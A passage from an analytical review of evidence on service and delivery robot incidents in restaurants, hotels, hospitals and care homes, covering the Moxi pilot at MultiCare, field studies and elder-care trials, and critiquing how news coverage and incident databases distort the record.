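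At least one Korean restaurant owner had foreseen the danger of using robots to serve galbitang. *외식업의 서비스 로봇 도입과 일터의 변화* (조, 2026), which draws on interviews with owners, workers and robot company staff, reports that the owner used robots in a pizza and pasta restaurant but refused to use them in another business that sold galbitang. The owner's concern was that a single accident there could cost more in compensation than the robots saved in wages. The owner preferred a cart pushed by a worker.

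The interviews also cover everyday incidents. Robots occasionally bump into people or trap them, but the collision itself rarely causes a serious injury. Dishes that fall off the robot can hurt someone, and so can a robot that tips over. In many restaurants customers lift the food off the trays themselves, so a hot bowl can scald a diner even when the robot is stationary. A buffet worker described harm from heavy lifting. Staff used to sort dirty dishes onto carts, but after the restaurant introduced robots to collect the dishes, staff had to lift heavy baskets of unsorted dishes off the robots, which the worker called really hard work.

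Interviews cannot provide a rate, and the robots were still uncommon. Only 0.2% of South Korean restaurants had one, according to a government-approved survey for 2023. But one owner whose restaurant had needed six floor staff kept one and brought in six robots and ordering tablets, and estimated that this saved about 12 million won a month. The remaining employee has to watch for children in the path of all six robots.

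The Japanese dealers could not say how often customers handle the robots roughly, because restaurants do not tell them and they can seldom tell from a repair request how the damage happened. They regarded such trouble as a matter between the restaurant and its customers, and one asked the researchers to think of the robot as a cart that happens to move by itself. 加藤 and colleagues recommend pooling reports from all restaurants so that dealers and manufacturers can learn from them. Their study is about tampering and rough handling, but restaurants presumably would not report a collision that breaks nothing either. None of these East Asian accounts cites an investigation by a consumer agency.

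### The hotel that removed its robots

The Henn na Hotel near Nagasaki opened in 2015 with robots as its main attraction. In January 2019 The Wall Street Journal reported that the hotel had withdrawn more than half of its 243 robots because they created work for the staff and annoyed guests. A doll-like assistant in the bedrooms mistook one guest's snoring for a request and kept waking him by asking him to repeat it. The two luggage robots could reach only about two dozen of the more than 100 rooms because they needed flat surfaces and could fail if they got wet. Dinosaur robots checked people in at the front desk, but employees had to photocopy foreign guests' passports by hand.

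Nobody got hurt, but the disruption led the Henn na Hotel to withdraw many of the robots that had made it famous. The newspaper's account relies on the memories of guests and employees and does not count how often people had to rescue a robot, so it cannot show which robots created more work than they saved. It does show that small failures can add up to a decision to withdraw robots. Most businesses could make that decision without press coverage, but Henn na's made the news because the hotel was known for its robots.

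### A collision with a police report

One case happened outdoors on a university campus, outside the settings covered here, but unlike the restaurant cases it has a police report based partly on the robot's own video. On 22 September 2023 a six-wheeled food delivery robot from Starship Technologies crossed in front of a 73-year-old parking attendant at Arizona State University. She waited for it to pass and walked behind it, and it then reversed into her lower leg and knocked her down, according to her lawsuit, which FOX 10 Phoenix's *Robot delivery gone wrong* (2026) summarises. The police report describes the robot reversing towards her again while she was still on the ground. Carey (2026), in *Can You Believe It?*, writes that it hit her a second time, but the police wording quoted in 404 Media's *Delivery Robot Knocked Over Pedestrian, Company Offered ‘Promo Codes’ to Apologize* is only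 that it "heads toward" her. She had a four-inch cut near her elbow and later complained of back pain and trouble walking. Her lawsuit alleges that the robot was defective and that an unnamed remote operator either failed to intervene or steered it into her. Starship blames her own negligence, her pre-existing injuries and a third party, and says she must prove any breach of duty. The reports mention no ruling. Like the crash tests described earlier, the case suggests that a knock on the leg can matter less than the fall that follows. The video alone may not settle whether software or a person made the robot reverse.

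### How cases reach the news

News coverage depends on how an incident looks as well as on how much harm it does. The Cupertino video was easy to share because it showed a cheerful-looking robot, flying chopsticks and three people ducking. A serving robot that bruises someone's shin in an empty aisle gives people nothing to share. The California spill received more attention in English than the half-blame judgment in Chaozhou.

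Settlements also hide cases. The girl in Xiangyang lost her teeth in November 2025, and 紫牛新闻 published its account in August 2026, when the family wanted 150,000 yuan and the company had offered 20,000 on top of the medical costs. Four days later the company said that the two sides had settled and that it would not disclose the terms for now, according to 羊城晚报's *宇树机器人踢掉女孩牙齿，涉事方回应* (2026). The public might never have heard of the injury if the first offer had been higher. The Chaozhou case also became public because the parents were not satisfied with a free meal and part of a medical bill.

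Insurers presumably know about some of the cases that never became public. Aju News reported that Lotte Insurance, a South Korean company, launched a policy in 2022 that covers almost any accident a robot causes on a shop's premises. If the company published its claims files, they would be a much better guide than the news to how often serving robots scald or trip people.

News coverage can greatly distort how common robot collisions seem and how often they seem to cause burns. For example, robots in a city might bump into 1,000 diners in a year without lasting harm and burn another 10. If the news covers one in 500 of the bumps and half of the burns, a reader will find two bumps and five burns. The reader would conclude that there were seven collisions and that most caused burns, when there were 1,010 and only about 1% did.

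Databases that collect AI incidents from the news inherit these gaps and can add errors. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, runs a monitor that uses AI to summarise and classify news reports. Its entry *Restaurant Service Robots Cause Disruption and Safety Concerns in Texas and California* combines the Cupertino case with one in Houston, for which it gives no restaurant, date or injury. The summary attributes "disruption, discomfort, and property damage" to robots that "malfunctioned or were improperly operated", without separating the two cities. This is too little to tell what kind of robot was involved in Houston or whether it did anything worse than get in the way, so it would be a mistake to count the case as an injury.

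The parts of the entry that can be checked against other sources raise doubts about its accuracy. To support the classification, it describes a single humanoid, evidently the one in Cupertino, and mentions broken dishware, although the employee spoke only of spilled sauces. It also describes an "AI malfunction", which both the employee and the company denied. It lists the system's task as recognition or object detection, but the robot was performing a preprogrammed dance, and the problem was that it apparently failed to take account of the table. The OECD does label the text as AI-generated and warns against presenting it as its official view.

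*Incident 813*, the entry on the Arizona collision in the AI Incident Database, is no more reliable. The database is a separate project that also collects news reports. The entry gives the incident date as 19 September 2024, when 404 Media made the police report available, but its own description places the collision in September 2023, so a count by incident date would put it in the wrong year. An automated classifier sensibly filed the incident under a lack of capability or robustness, but also added "unfair discrimination and misrepresentation", and the entry records that no person has corrected the result. The entry lists news reports from 404 Media and The Verge, but The Verge was relaying 404 Media's story, so both are based on the same police file.

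## Hospital field studies and staff accounts

When a delivery robot blocks a corridor for ten minutes, it leads to no injury claim and rarely makes the news. Ward staff notice, and occasionally so does a researcher observing them. *Robots in Organizations* (Mutlu and Forlizzi, 2008) studied a hospital that used an autonomous delivery robot and found that some units welcomed it while others resisted it.

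### One robot, two kinds of ward

Mutlu and Forlizzi used ethnography, observing people at work and asking them about it. The robot was a TUG, according to Bakadesuyo's *How do people react to a robot colleague?*, a blog post that quotes some of the staff. On the post-partum units, which care for new mothers, the robot became part of the routine, and one worker called it "my buddy". Staff on the cancer ward found it extremely annoying. In Scienceline's *Artificial (emotional) intelligence* (2013), Forlizzi recalled that caregivers there kicked the robot and cursed at it, while people on the maternity ward decorated it and sang to it.

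Mutlu and Forlizzi gave three reasons for the resistance on the medical units: staff had little tolerance for interruptions, they saw a mismatch between the effort the robot required and the benefit they got, and traffic and clutter in its path caused breakdowns. *A robot as a co-worker?* (Boinot, 2010) explains how some of these problems arose. The robot ran at fixed hours and needed someone to load linen into it. Cancer-ward staff often had to drop what they were doing to take a patient to the operating theatre, so the robot could arrive when nobody was there to load it. On the post-natal unit, a maintenance worker with no patients to move was always available.

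Much of the difference therefore came from the wards rather than the robot. A hospital that tries a robot on its calmest ward may get results that don't hold elsewhere in the building. The study cannot show which of the three reasons mattered most, because the same units had both the emergencies and the clutter. It is also nearly twenty years old, and newer robots are better at steering around a stray trolley, though someone still has to load most of them.

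### A slow robot on an orthopaedic ward

*Hospital robot at work* (Ljungblad, Kotrbova and colleagues, 2012) studied RobCab, a lime-green robot that carried blood samples in a small Swedish hospital in 2011. Ljungblad told Scienceline that the nurses did not appreciate it at first. They warmed to it as it kept carrying samples, and one nicknamed it Kermit. According to *When Hospital Robots Ask Staff for Help* (Siwek and Świetlicka, 2026), the staff alternately treated the robot as an alien object, a machine, a worker and a work partner. A satisfaction survey on a single day could easily record only one of these attitudes.

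RobCab had sensors to detect people in its path, but it reacted slowly. Ljungblad said that people were unsure whether it would move aside, which led to traffic jams, and that they eventually kept well away from it. This probably prevented some collisions, but it relied on people getting out of the way, which is hard for orthopaedic patients on crutches. Ljungblad said that someone just out of surgery doesn't "want to get run over by a robot". Scienceline's account mentions no collision.

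### What later studies add

Rasmussen, Schneider-Kamp and colleagues (2024), in *New colleague or gimmick hurdle?*, reviewed 40 studies of how hospital staff experience robots and sorted the findings into seven barriers and seven facilitators. They concluded that most barriers concerned how hospitals organise work. Staff who ran into unpredictable problems saw little use in the robots, and hospitals that neglected staff concerns often failed to make the robots part of daily work. In a few of the studies, employees had to take on new roles and less popular tasks they had not asked for.

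The figure of 40 overstates the evidence on delivery robots because the review also covers surgical robots, humanoids and telepresence machines. At least 11 of the 40 are reviews or position papers, and only about a fifth list observation among their methods. The review excludes Mutlu and Forlizzi's study because it covers only work published after the start of 2009.

In *Evaluating Nursing Work Systems and Identifying Barriers for Robotic Technology Integration* (Georgadarellis, Benjamin and colleagues, 2026), an engineer observed nursing staff at a large New England teaching hospital for 53 hours, on day shifts only. The team listed 78 barriers to robots and other technology, including confused, aggressive or uncooperative patients, people who fail to return equipment, and devices that work at a different pace from the nurses. The team had also planned to study how nurses used robots, but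 it saw so few in use that it changed the focus to barriers. The list therefore describes conditions that a robot would meet rather than failures that the observer saw.

Timings of robots at work are even scarcer. Georgadarellis and colleagues describe a 2011 study in which a hospital pharmacy with TUG robots shortened the time from order to label printing, the time to prepare orders, and the time from final check to delivery. A robot that carries medicines cannot speed up label printing, so the pharmacy presumably changed other parts of its work too. In *Use of Robots in Critical Care*, Teng, Ding and See (2022) judged that what appears to be the same study had only partly controlled for other causes. They concluded that robots for dispensing and delivering drugs increased efficiency and saved money, but only two of the 33 studies they reviewed concerned such robots. They also found that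 every robot had technical limitations and hidden costs.

A longer field study, described by Siwek and Świetlicka, found no such gain in the seven months after a nuclear medicine ward received a delivery robot and a communication app. The combination had no direct effect on how far nurses walked or how much stress they felt. More walks were associated with more interruption and stress, so reducing walks might have helped, but the robot apparently did not reduce them enough.

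### The Moxi pilot at MultiCare

MultiCare, a group of 13 hospitals in Washington State, began using the Moxi delivery robot in January 2023, and by August 2025 two of its hospitals had stopped using it. Moxi, made by Diligent Robotics of Austin, Texas, weighs 136 kg and is about 1.5 m tall. It has storage compartments and a single arm for operating doors and lifts.

The pilot started with four robots at Deaconess Hospital in Spokane. The Spokesman-Review's *Deaconess rolls out nurse robots amid staff shortages* reports that the robots were not to enter patient rooms or interact with patients. The American Hospital Association's *Telling the Hospital Story* describes the Deaconess deployment as a three-month trial, after which hospital staff would decide whether they wanted robots at other sites. In May, MultiCare (2023) announced four robots for Tacoma General and Mary Bridge Children's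 Hospital to give nurses more time for patient care. At the peak, 14 robots worked in five hospitals.

The Washington State Nurses Association's *Tacoma General’s newest employee works 22 hours a day* reports that David Keepnews, executive director of the nurses' union, objected that MultiCare was introducing new technology without involving nurses. The union did not oppose the robots in principle.

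The most detailed account from the wards is Proof News' *Can Robots Help Busy Nurses?*, published in June 2026. Atalia Lapkin, an intensive care nurse at Good Samaritan Hospital in Puyallup, said that Moxi often got lost in the corridors. At the lifts, it called for help with the buttons and went back and forth between the doors, unable to identify which lift to take. If something blocked its charging spot, it spun in circles. Eventually it needed a human handler to accompany it, which Lapkin said became a running joke.

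Lapkin and her colleagues did not give Moxi blood samples because the robot got lost between floors, and they feared the samples would reach the laboratory too late to be usable. Nurses could instead send samples through pneumatic tubes, which carry small containers by air pressure and were already installed at both Good Samaritan and Tacoma General. One Good Samaritan nurse said that staff used Moxi most often to send sweets to other floors.

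The most serious event took place in a lift at Tacoma General. A nurse who asked to remain anonymous said that a colleague was riding up when Moxi got in after her and "kind of wedged her into a corner". She could not get out, so she had to ride to the robot's floor, wait for it to leave and go back down. The account does not mention an injury. UNC Hospitals has a rule that staff should let a robot ride alone, but a person already in the lift can follow it only by getting out as the robot arrives, and may have no room to pass once it has entered. To close this gap, the fleet software would have to keep the robot out of an occupied lift, or the robot would have to back out when it detects somebody.

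Good Samaritan stopped using Moxi in July 2024 and Tacoma General in August 2025. Managers at Tacoma General told staff by email that "utilization of the robots was not extensive". MultiCare's spokesperson, Scott Thompson, also said the cost did not match the use, according to *14 Robots Were Supposed to Help Nurses. The Experiment Failed*, a Nurse.org article. Diligent charges hospitals a recurring fee, and its new owner expects each hospital to bring in $200,000 to $400,000 a year. A hospital that pays $300,000 a year would pay $30 per delivery if the robots made 10,000 deliveries a year and $150 if they made 2,000.

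### The replies, and the hospitals that kept Moxi

Andrea Thomaz, Diligent's co-founder and chief executive, told Proof News that MultiCare was an important early partner that had helped the company "refine elevator integration" and solve other problems. She said Diligent had kept engineers on site for an extended period and that she hoped to work with MultiCare again on its next robot. MultiCare said it had learned what worked well and what needed adjusting. In their published replies, neither company disputed that the robots had trouble with lifts or mentioned the trapped nurse.

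Thomaz also rejected the comparison with pneumatic tubes. She said that tubes carry "small, time-sensitive items between fixed endpoints", while Moxi handles bulkier loads and trips with several stops. That is a fair point about a bag of supplies, but a blood sample is small and time-sensitive, so by her own description the nurses were right to put it in the tube. MultiCare, however, had presented specimen delivery as one of the robot's jobs.

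Moxi seemed more useful in Spokane, perhaps partly because Deaconess had no tube system (Seattle Met, 2023). Someone would otherwise have had to walk each of the robot's samples to the laboratory. In *More Than a Helper*, MultiCare executives Busick and Jackson wrote warmly about the robots there. *MultiCare rolls out nursing aid robots to 2 hospitals*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reported that the four robots had saved nurses 4.92 million steps within about four months.

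That comes to roughly 10,000 steps per robot per day, or about 7 km. It looks like the distance the robots drove, converted into steps. Georgadarellis and colleagues cite another Moxi pilot where the robot's own travel was given in steps, at more than 15,750 a day. If so, the Deaconess figure equals the steps saved only if a nurse would have walked the robot's entire route and nobody walked beside the robot.

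At two other hospitals, Edward and Elmhurst in Illinois, Moxi saved staff almost 9,500 hours over ten months, according to a Diligent case study summarised in Robinson's *You've Got Moxi* (2024). That is about 950 hours a month, roughly the working time of six full-time employees. The American Hospital Association's *Collaborative Robot Aims to Ease Stress on Nurses* reports that ChristianaCare, a hospital group in Delaware, bought five robots with a $1.5 million grant from the American Nurses Foundation. Nurse.org lists ChristianaCare, Northwestern Medicine and Rochester General Hospital among the current users.

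Proof News asked 14 hospitals that had introduced the Moxi robot whether they still used it. Five said they did and nine did not reply, so the share still using it could be anywhere from 36% to 100%. Continued use is better evidence of the robot's usefulness than a press release, because these hospitals have had time to discover its drawbacks. However, continued use doesn't show how often staff have to intervene when the robot gets into difficulty.

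Diligent says it has deployed nearly 100 Moxi robots in more than 25 hospital systems since 2019, and that they have completed over 1.3 million tasks. The company had raised more than $100 million from investors when Serve Robotics, which makes food delivery robots, bought it for $29 million in January 2026. The low price suggests that the business had disappointed its investors, but it doesn't mean the robots worked poorly. Serve's chief executive said that Diligent would supply indoor navigation data to improve Serve's models.

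### Why the task count and the nurses can both be right

MultiCare probably contributed little to Diligent's figure of 1.3 million. If each of MultiCare's 14 robots had completed five tasks a day for a year, the total would be 25,550, or about 2% of that figure. Every one of those trips could have annoyed the staff with little effect on the national count.

A robot can complete a task without saving staff time. Suppose a nurse takes 8 minutes to fetch supplies, while loading and unloading a robot takes staff 3 minutes. If a handler must also spend 12 minutes walking with the robot and returning, the robot delivery takes 15 minutes of staff time.

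| Trip | Nurse's time saved | Staff time spent | Net saving | Tasks counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supplies, robot travels alone | 8 min | 3 min | 5 min | 1 |
| Supplies, handler goes along | 8 min | 15 min | −7 min | 1 |
| Sweets for another floor | 0 min | 3 min | −3 min | 1 |

With these invented figures, the robot takes more time than it saves if more than five in twelve supply trips need a handler. The number of completed tasks is the same however many trips need one. Proof News and Nurse.org report Diligent's total without defining a task or saying how many times someone had to help.

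Failures can also be rare nationally but common on a particular ward. If one attempt failed for every hundred that succeeded, there would have been 13,000 failures by now, and hospitals with old lifts and long corridors between buildings would have had far more than their share. A robot that makes 20 trips a day and gets stuck on one in 20 will get stuck once a day on average, and the nurses nearest the lift will remember that better than the 19 successful deliveries to other people.

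*Collaborative Robotics, Mobile Platforms, and Total Laboratory Automation in Clinical Diagnostics* overinterprets Diligent's count. It cites an earlier figure of 1.25 million, which it calls deliveries, as a demonstration that such robots "operate effectively in unstructured environments". The figure shows that the robots can finish a great many trips, but it gives no information about the trips they did not finish. The review also describes a pilot at the Mayo Clinic in which a different robot, Proxie, took specimens from intake to sorting areas and completed every task without an escort. Diligent's total lacks that kind of detail, although Proxie's route was probably much simpler than Moxi's.

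Figures for hours saved need the same care. *A State Based Dispatch Controller for Hospital Delivery Robots* (2026) points out that an automated trip does not necessarily give a nurse a continuous stretch of time for patients. If the 9,500 hours saved in Illinois came in five-minute pieces, there would be 114,000 of them. Some would be long enough to help a patient to the toilet, but many would be lost to the next interruption. Siwek and Świetlicka found in a simulation that robots also create interruptions when they call on staff who are already busy.

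### Watching, remembering and posting

Mutlu and Forlizzi observed staff dealing with the robot rather than relying only on what people remembered. Their study is therefore good evidence of how a robot can disrupt a ward's work, but not of how many wards have this problem. *A State Based Dispatch Controller for Hospital Delivery Robots* warns that results from one hospital do not transfer to another unless the two have comparable workflows and resources. The explanation for the disruption applies more widely than the result, because a manager at any hospital can ask who will be free to load the robot at ten in the morning.

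The MultiCare accounts are testimony from people with a stake in the matter. Ruth Gelbach, another nurse at Good Samaritan, said that the robot arrived during contract negotiations, when nurses were asking for extra staff so that they could take breaks. To her, this suggested that robots were worth spending money on and nurses were not. *Saying goodbye to Moxi, the AI-powered robot* (Nodell, 2026), a mock obituary in the union's newsletter, reports that the robots "often got in the way" and needed an escort between floors. It ends by suggesting investment in safe staffing instead of flowers. Nodell also wrote that MultiCare had used the robot for less than two years, although about 27 months passed between the announcement for Tacoma General and the end of its use there.

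People with an interest in defending the robots confirmed some of the testimony. Managers admitted that staff seldom used the robots, and Diligent acknowledged work on the lifts. The story of the trapped nurse has no such support and comes second-hand from an anonymous colleague. It is still plausible, because a 136 kg machine leaves little room in a lift and the colleague had no obvious reason to invent the story. These accounts are strong evidence that Moxi served some wards badly at two hospitals, but they don't show how it performed at the other three or in Illinois.

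Online posts are even weaker evidence. Stephanie Tulk Jesso, a systems scientist at Binghamton University, examined Reddit posts about the Moxi robot. Proof News reports that all 19 users who claimed direct experience of it felt negatively about it. This doesn't show how most users feel, because people who post are not a random sample, and unhappy nurses are probably more likely to post than satisfied ones. Nobody can check where the 19 worked, and several might have come from the same hospital.

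Tulk Jesso, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) report in *The translation and implementation of robotics and embodied AI in healthcare* that opinions of TUG on Reddit tended to be neutral. This makes it harder to dismiss the negative opinions of the other robot as Reddit users complaining about every robot. The difference might reflect the machines or what people expected of them. People are likely to expect more of a robot with heart-shaped eyes and an arm, which management presents as help for overworked nurses, than of a motorised cart.

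Tulk Jesso and colleagues also state that neither robot had any peer-reviewed publication with evidence of its usefulness. For TUG this is too strong, because the 2011 pharmacy study appeared in a peer-reviewed journal. Their broader complaint, that companies sell more hospital robots than researchers evaluate, is better supported. *A systematic review of collaborative robots for nurses* (Babalola, Gaston and colleagues, 2024) likewise found little evidence on how such robots are being used. Tulk Jesso is also an author of that review, and Proof News interviewed her for its article, so these sources are not fully independent of one another.

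### Disruptions that could have harmed a patient

None of these accounts reports an injured patient, though a few of the disruptions could have led to an injury, especially those involving blood samples. Blood cells in a tube keep consuming glucose and releasing potassium, so a late sample can give a misleading result or force the laboratory to ask for another. For an intensive care patient, that means a second blood draw and delayed treatment. Proof News reports that the nurses expected discarded samples and delayed care if they relied on Moxi, but it does not identify a sample that was actually lost. The nurses sensibly kept blood off the robot, so the absence of harm does not show that it could have delivered samples safely.

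A hospital that sends samples by robot could fairly easily check whether late or rejected samples became more common after the robot arrived. The laboratory records when each sample arrives and which ones it rejects, and the ward usually records when the nurse drew the blood. These records would show an increase even if nobody on the ward had complained.

In the lift incident, the robot could have crushed the nurse against the wall if it had kept pushing. It also took her away from where she was going. A detour of a few minutes is usually harmless, but it could be fatal if the nurse is on the way to a patient who has stopped breathing. The anonymous colleague did not say what the nurse was doing at the time or whether anyone was waiting for her.

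On the Swedish ward, the danger was a direct collision with someone recovering from surgery. The evidence for such a danger at MultiCare is weaker than a Nurse.org headline suggests. It called the Moxi robots "more of a tripping hazard than a helping hand", but the nurses in the article said only that the robots were annoying and got in the way, and the article does not describe anyone tripping.

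Robots could also contribute to medication errors by interrupting nurses. Siwek and Świetlicka cite research that associates interruptions of hospital nurses with errors in giving medicines. A nurse who stops counting tablets to free a robot from a doorway might lose count, and the error report would probably omit the robot. None of these studies measured medication errors before and after a robot arrived, so the link to robots remains a reasonable suspicion.

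Even a robot that works perfectly replaces some of the walks on which nurses notice problems. Ross Koppel, a professor of medical informatics at the University of Pennsylvania, told Proof News that a nurse in the hallway may see a patient struggling, hear someone gasp or spot a dangerous reading on a monitor. But a nurse who stays on the ward while the robot goes to the pharmacy is closer to her own patients. Which effect is larger would depend on where the nurse would have walked and how she uses the time saved.

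## Elder care studies and the meaning of zero recorded harm

Many care-home residents cannot step out of a robot's way, and some could not tell anyone afterwards that it had hit them. Researchers have nevertheless run robots among them for weeks at a time, and mention no injuries in their papers. This is stronger evidence of safety if many people encountered the robot and someone was checking for harm.

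### A patrolling robot in Vienna

Hebesberger, Koertner and colleagues (2017), in *A Long-Term Autonomous Robot at a Care Hospital*, studied the first of several trials at Haus der Barmherzigkeit in Vienna, which ran for 15 days in May and June 2014. About 350 people live there, many of them with dementia or several serious illnesses. The cone-shaped robot was 1.75 m tall, weighed 75 kg and had a bumper around its widest part. During office hours it patrolled the ground-floor corridors, checking for open doors and a missing fire extinguisher. Twice a day it stood in the lobby and offered information on a touchscreen.

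The corridors were wide but busy. Porters pushed residents in beds and wheelchairs, while other residents made their own way to the cafeteria or hairdresser with walking aids. The site also has a kindergarten.

The paper gives no figure for the staff time the robot took up, but it describes one cause. When the robot lost its position, it played a recorded request for help, and its screen showed people how to push it back to the middle of the corridor. Six of the ten employees interviewed had come across it in this state. Two of them helped, and the other four went to find someone else, so a single stop could occupy two people.

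Specialists also had to step in. *The STRANDS Project* (Hawes, Burbridge and colleagues, 2016), a paper on the European research project behind the robot, reports 18 runs over almost 21 days in 2014, including the pilot phase. A run ended when the system failed beyond recovery or needed an expert, so runs lasted little more than a day on average. In 2015 there were five runs in 27 days, averaging about five and a half days each.

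Staff were divided about the robot's safety. Of the 56 who answered the question, 63% felt safe when they met it in a corridor. However, 25 of 45 did not find its behaviour predictable, and 40% of those who answered found it difficult when the robot had to get out of their way. Interviewees were unsure whether it could detect them, and its sudden appearances seemed to frighten people.

The team watched for 12 hours and saw 226 encounters between people and the robot. The observers always sat in the lobby while the robot was greeting people at its usual spot, so they did not watch it drive among the wheelchairs. Technical problems also forced them to skip six sessions, so they missed some of the times when the robot was working worst. Only 70 of about 465 employees returned the questionnaire, and the team did not give it to residents because many could not have answered it reliably. The paper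 reports no injuries, but it does not mention anyone counting them.

### Bumper stops and long walks

The closest thing to a near-miss log in these trials comes from 2015, when the project ran one robot at the care hospital and another in an English office. When something pressed a robot's bumper, a hardware cut-off kept it from driving until a person pushed it clear. Hawes and colleagues counted 325 attempts to recover from such stops, of which 177 succeeded. The robots covered 67.7 km in total, so if each successful attempt ended a separate stop, the bumper stopped a robot on average at least once every 380 m or so.

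The published count of bumper activations is frustrating because it does not separate the care hospital from the office, or contact with people from contact with furniture. In the office, the robot's recoveries from failures clustered near doors and desks, which suggests that furniture was often the cause. Somebody may also have pressed the bumper on purpose. A record of what the bumper touched would have made this maintenance statistic useful as safety evidence.

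The robot returned to Vienna for 19 weeks from November 2016. It drove more than 87 km along the ground-floor corridors and performed 6,866 tasks, according to *3DOF Pedestrian Trajectory Prediction Learned from Long-Term Autonomous Mobile Robot Deployment Data* (2017). The paper uses the deployment for data on how people walk and gives no count of collisions or injuries.

*Robot deployment in long-term care* (Gerling, Hebesberger and colleagues, 2016) describes a month in which the robot accompanied indoor walking groups for people with severe dementia twice a week, setting the pace and playing music. Some participants sang or danced along, and one restless woman stayed closer to the group. But when the robot got stuck, the physiotherapists found it more of a burden than a help, because they had to deal with it as well as the group.

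Gerling and colleagues also noticed that engineers and residents can mean different things by "safe". To a robotics researcher, a safe robot does not actively drive into anyone. Such a robot may still come very close to a person or cut across their path, and the person may see it as a threat. Older people who are unsure of their balance may also grow anxious near a moving robot. Engineers usually make robots stop when in doubt, but the resulting long waits and stuttering movements make the robots hard to predict. A robot could meet a safety standard and still seem threatening or unpredictable to the people around it.

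### Lifting, companion and exercise robots in Japan

The anthropologist James Wright spent seven months in a Japanese care home he calls Sakura, watching staff before, during and after trials of three robots. Hug lifted residents, Paro was the robotic seal described earlier, and Pepper was a humanoid for recreation and exercise. Wright's 2023 book, *Robots Won't Save Japan*, describes the fieldwork.

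The care workers rejected Hug, perhaps more firmly than the other two robots, even though more than 80% of them had back pain. Wright told Danely in *Relatives and Robots* that they wanted to care with their own hands and thought it disrespectful to move a person, as one of them put it, "like a piece of luggage". They also had practical objections. Hundt's review of the book, *Can 'Robots Won't Save Japan' Save Robotics* (2024), explains that staff had to move the robot before every transfer of a person, and that it was too large for some rooms and corridors and caused traffic jams.

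None of these accounts puts the extra work in hours. Asian Robotics Review's *Are Eldercare Robots Ineffective* quotes Wright's list of the jobs involved. Staff had to move, clean, start, operate and store the robots, explain them to residents again and again, and watch them constantly during use. Small jobs like these add up. If fetching Hug and putting it back takes two minutes, and a resident needs eight lifts a day, that is 16 minutes a day for one resident and 2 hours 40 minutes for ten. (The figures are illustrative, and staff could save some of this time by lifting neighbours one after another.)

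The accounts by Danely and Hundt mention no injury at Sakura, and a researcher who spent seven months there would probably have heard of a serious one. But the robots were constantly supervised, which may have prevented injuries, so this is weak evidence that they would be safe if staff left them alone with residents. Leaving them alone is the only way to save much labour. Pepper still seems to need supervision. At a care facility that a columnist visited for Gulf Today's *AI is coming for our aging parents ready or not* (2026), a human handler stood beside the robot during an exercise class, doing the same movements, and could have caught a resident who lost their balance.

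A second complication is that an unused lifting robot injures nobody, but staff who lift by hand instead go on hurting their backs. A fair account of Hug's safety would include the injuries it could have prevented, and the people at Sakura who turned it down were the ones with sore backs. In Asia Times in May 2026, a researcher reported that some family carers and care workers in Japan welcomed robotic help with lifting, though others feared that care would become impersonal.

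Paro raised concerns about emotional attachment rather than collisions. A resident with dementia, whom Wright calls Ito, became so attached to the robotic seal that she wanted to eat with it and take it back to her room, and she spoke to people less often. Some staff thought it was good for her, while others feared that it was making her dementia worse by encouraging her to withdraw. Hundt objects that the book says little about how Ito saw it. The seal might have been a relief from noise and company, in which case taking it away would have harmed her. Outside observers can't determine whether the seal harmed her, and accident forms have no place to record this kind of possible harm. Hundt also cites earlier research in which concern about infection was one of the barriers to using Paro, which has fur that many people stroke.

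### A small robot in disaster-hit care homes

Haba, Miyashita and colleagues did ask about accidents in their study, *Nonverbal AI-Based Communication Robot for Staff in Disaster-Affected Care Facilities* (2026). They tested whether a robot called LOVOT could comfort care workers on Japan's Noto Peninsula, where an earthquake and then floods had struck in 2024. LOVOT is a warm, wheeled robot that weighs 4.2 kg. It follows people about and makes noises but does not talk.

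The study covered a dementia unit and a general unit in one care home and a short-stay unit in a second facility. Each unit spent two weeks without the robot, two with it, two without it and two with it again before giving it up. The robot roamed around the staff stations from 8 a.m. to midnight. It made no measurable difference to the staff's wellbeing or quality of life.

At the end of each phase with the robot, staff rated three safety items on a five-point scale. The table gives the median for two of them, with the range of the middle half of the answers in brackets.

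| Unit | Staff | Collisions, first phase | Collisions, second phase | Falls or accidents, first phase | Falls or accidents, second phase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dementia care | 25 | 1 (1–3) | 1 (1–2.75) | 1 (1–1.75) | 1 (1–1) |
| General care | 12 | 1 (1–2.25) | 1 (1–2.25) | 1 (1–1) | 1 (1–1) |
| Short stay | 12 | 3 (1–4) | 3 (2.75–3.25) | 1 (1–1.25) | 1 (1–3) |

The scale's wording appears only in an appendix, so a rating of 3 cannot be converted into a number of collisions. If higher ratings mean more collisions, at least half of the short-stay staff noticed some, as did a minority in the other units. In the second phase, about a quarter of the short-stay staff also gave a rating of 3 or more for falls or accidents caused by the robot. Yet Haba and colleagues write that nobody reported an adverse event caused by the robot.

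The two results are compatible, because a bump from a 4.2 kg robot will seldom hurt anyone and staff may not have thought it worth reporting. But the robot's low weight does not protect someone who trips over it. The team acknowledges that the robot's sensors cannot avoid every object and recommends more careful placement wherever frail older people might wander into staff areas. The short-stay unit had more residents who could walk about, which might also explain its higher ratings, but with only 12 staff in the unit this is a guess.

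The alternating design did not help assess safety because the team asked about wellbeing in every phase but about falls and collisions only when the robot was there, leaving no robot-free period for comparison. The statistical tests show only that ratings did not differ significantly between the first and second phases with the robot. The analysis also excluded nine of the original 58 staff, who had changed jobs or left questionnaires incomplete, and the team did not survey residents.

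### A robot for radioactive patients

A 2018 trial at three hospitals in Shanghai and Wuhan looked for harm more systematically. Patients who have swallowed radioactive iodine-131, usually after surgery for thyroid cancer, expose the people near them to radiation, so hospitals isolate them. Li, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Effectiveness of mobile robots collecting vital signs and radiation dose rate*, tested a robot that took these patients' temperature and blood pressure and measured their radiation in place of a nurse.

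The researchers listed in advance what might go wrong, including a collision with the patient, the robot driving off before the measurement was complete, a blood pressure cuff squeezing too hard, and skin irritation. They also checked for malfunctions such as random wandering or spinning. Twelve of the 72 patients had a total of 13 adverse events. None were serious, and the researchers attributed none to the robot.

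That is plausible, because a radioactive drug is a likelier cause of most complaints than a thermometer on wheels. But the paper does not describe the 13 events or explain how the researchers ruled out the robot. The trial was randomised only in the order of measurement. Every patient had both the robot and the ordinary instruments, so there was no robot-free group whose adverse events could serve as a comparison. The paper is also careless in places. Its abstract says that the readings from robot and instruments did not differ significantly, and then gives P values below 0.05, which normally means that they did. (The differences were small.)

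Li and colleagues excluded people with cognitive impairment, poor sight or hearing, heart disease or aggressive behaviour, and accepted nobody over 65. These were sensible precautions for a first trial, but they would rule out nearly everyone who lives in a Viennese care hospital.

### The rule of three

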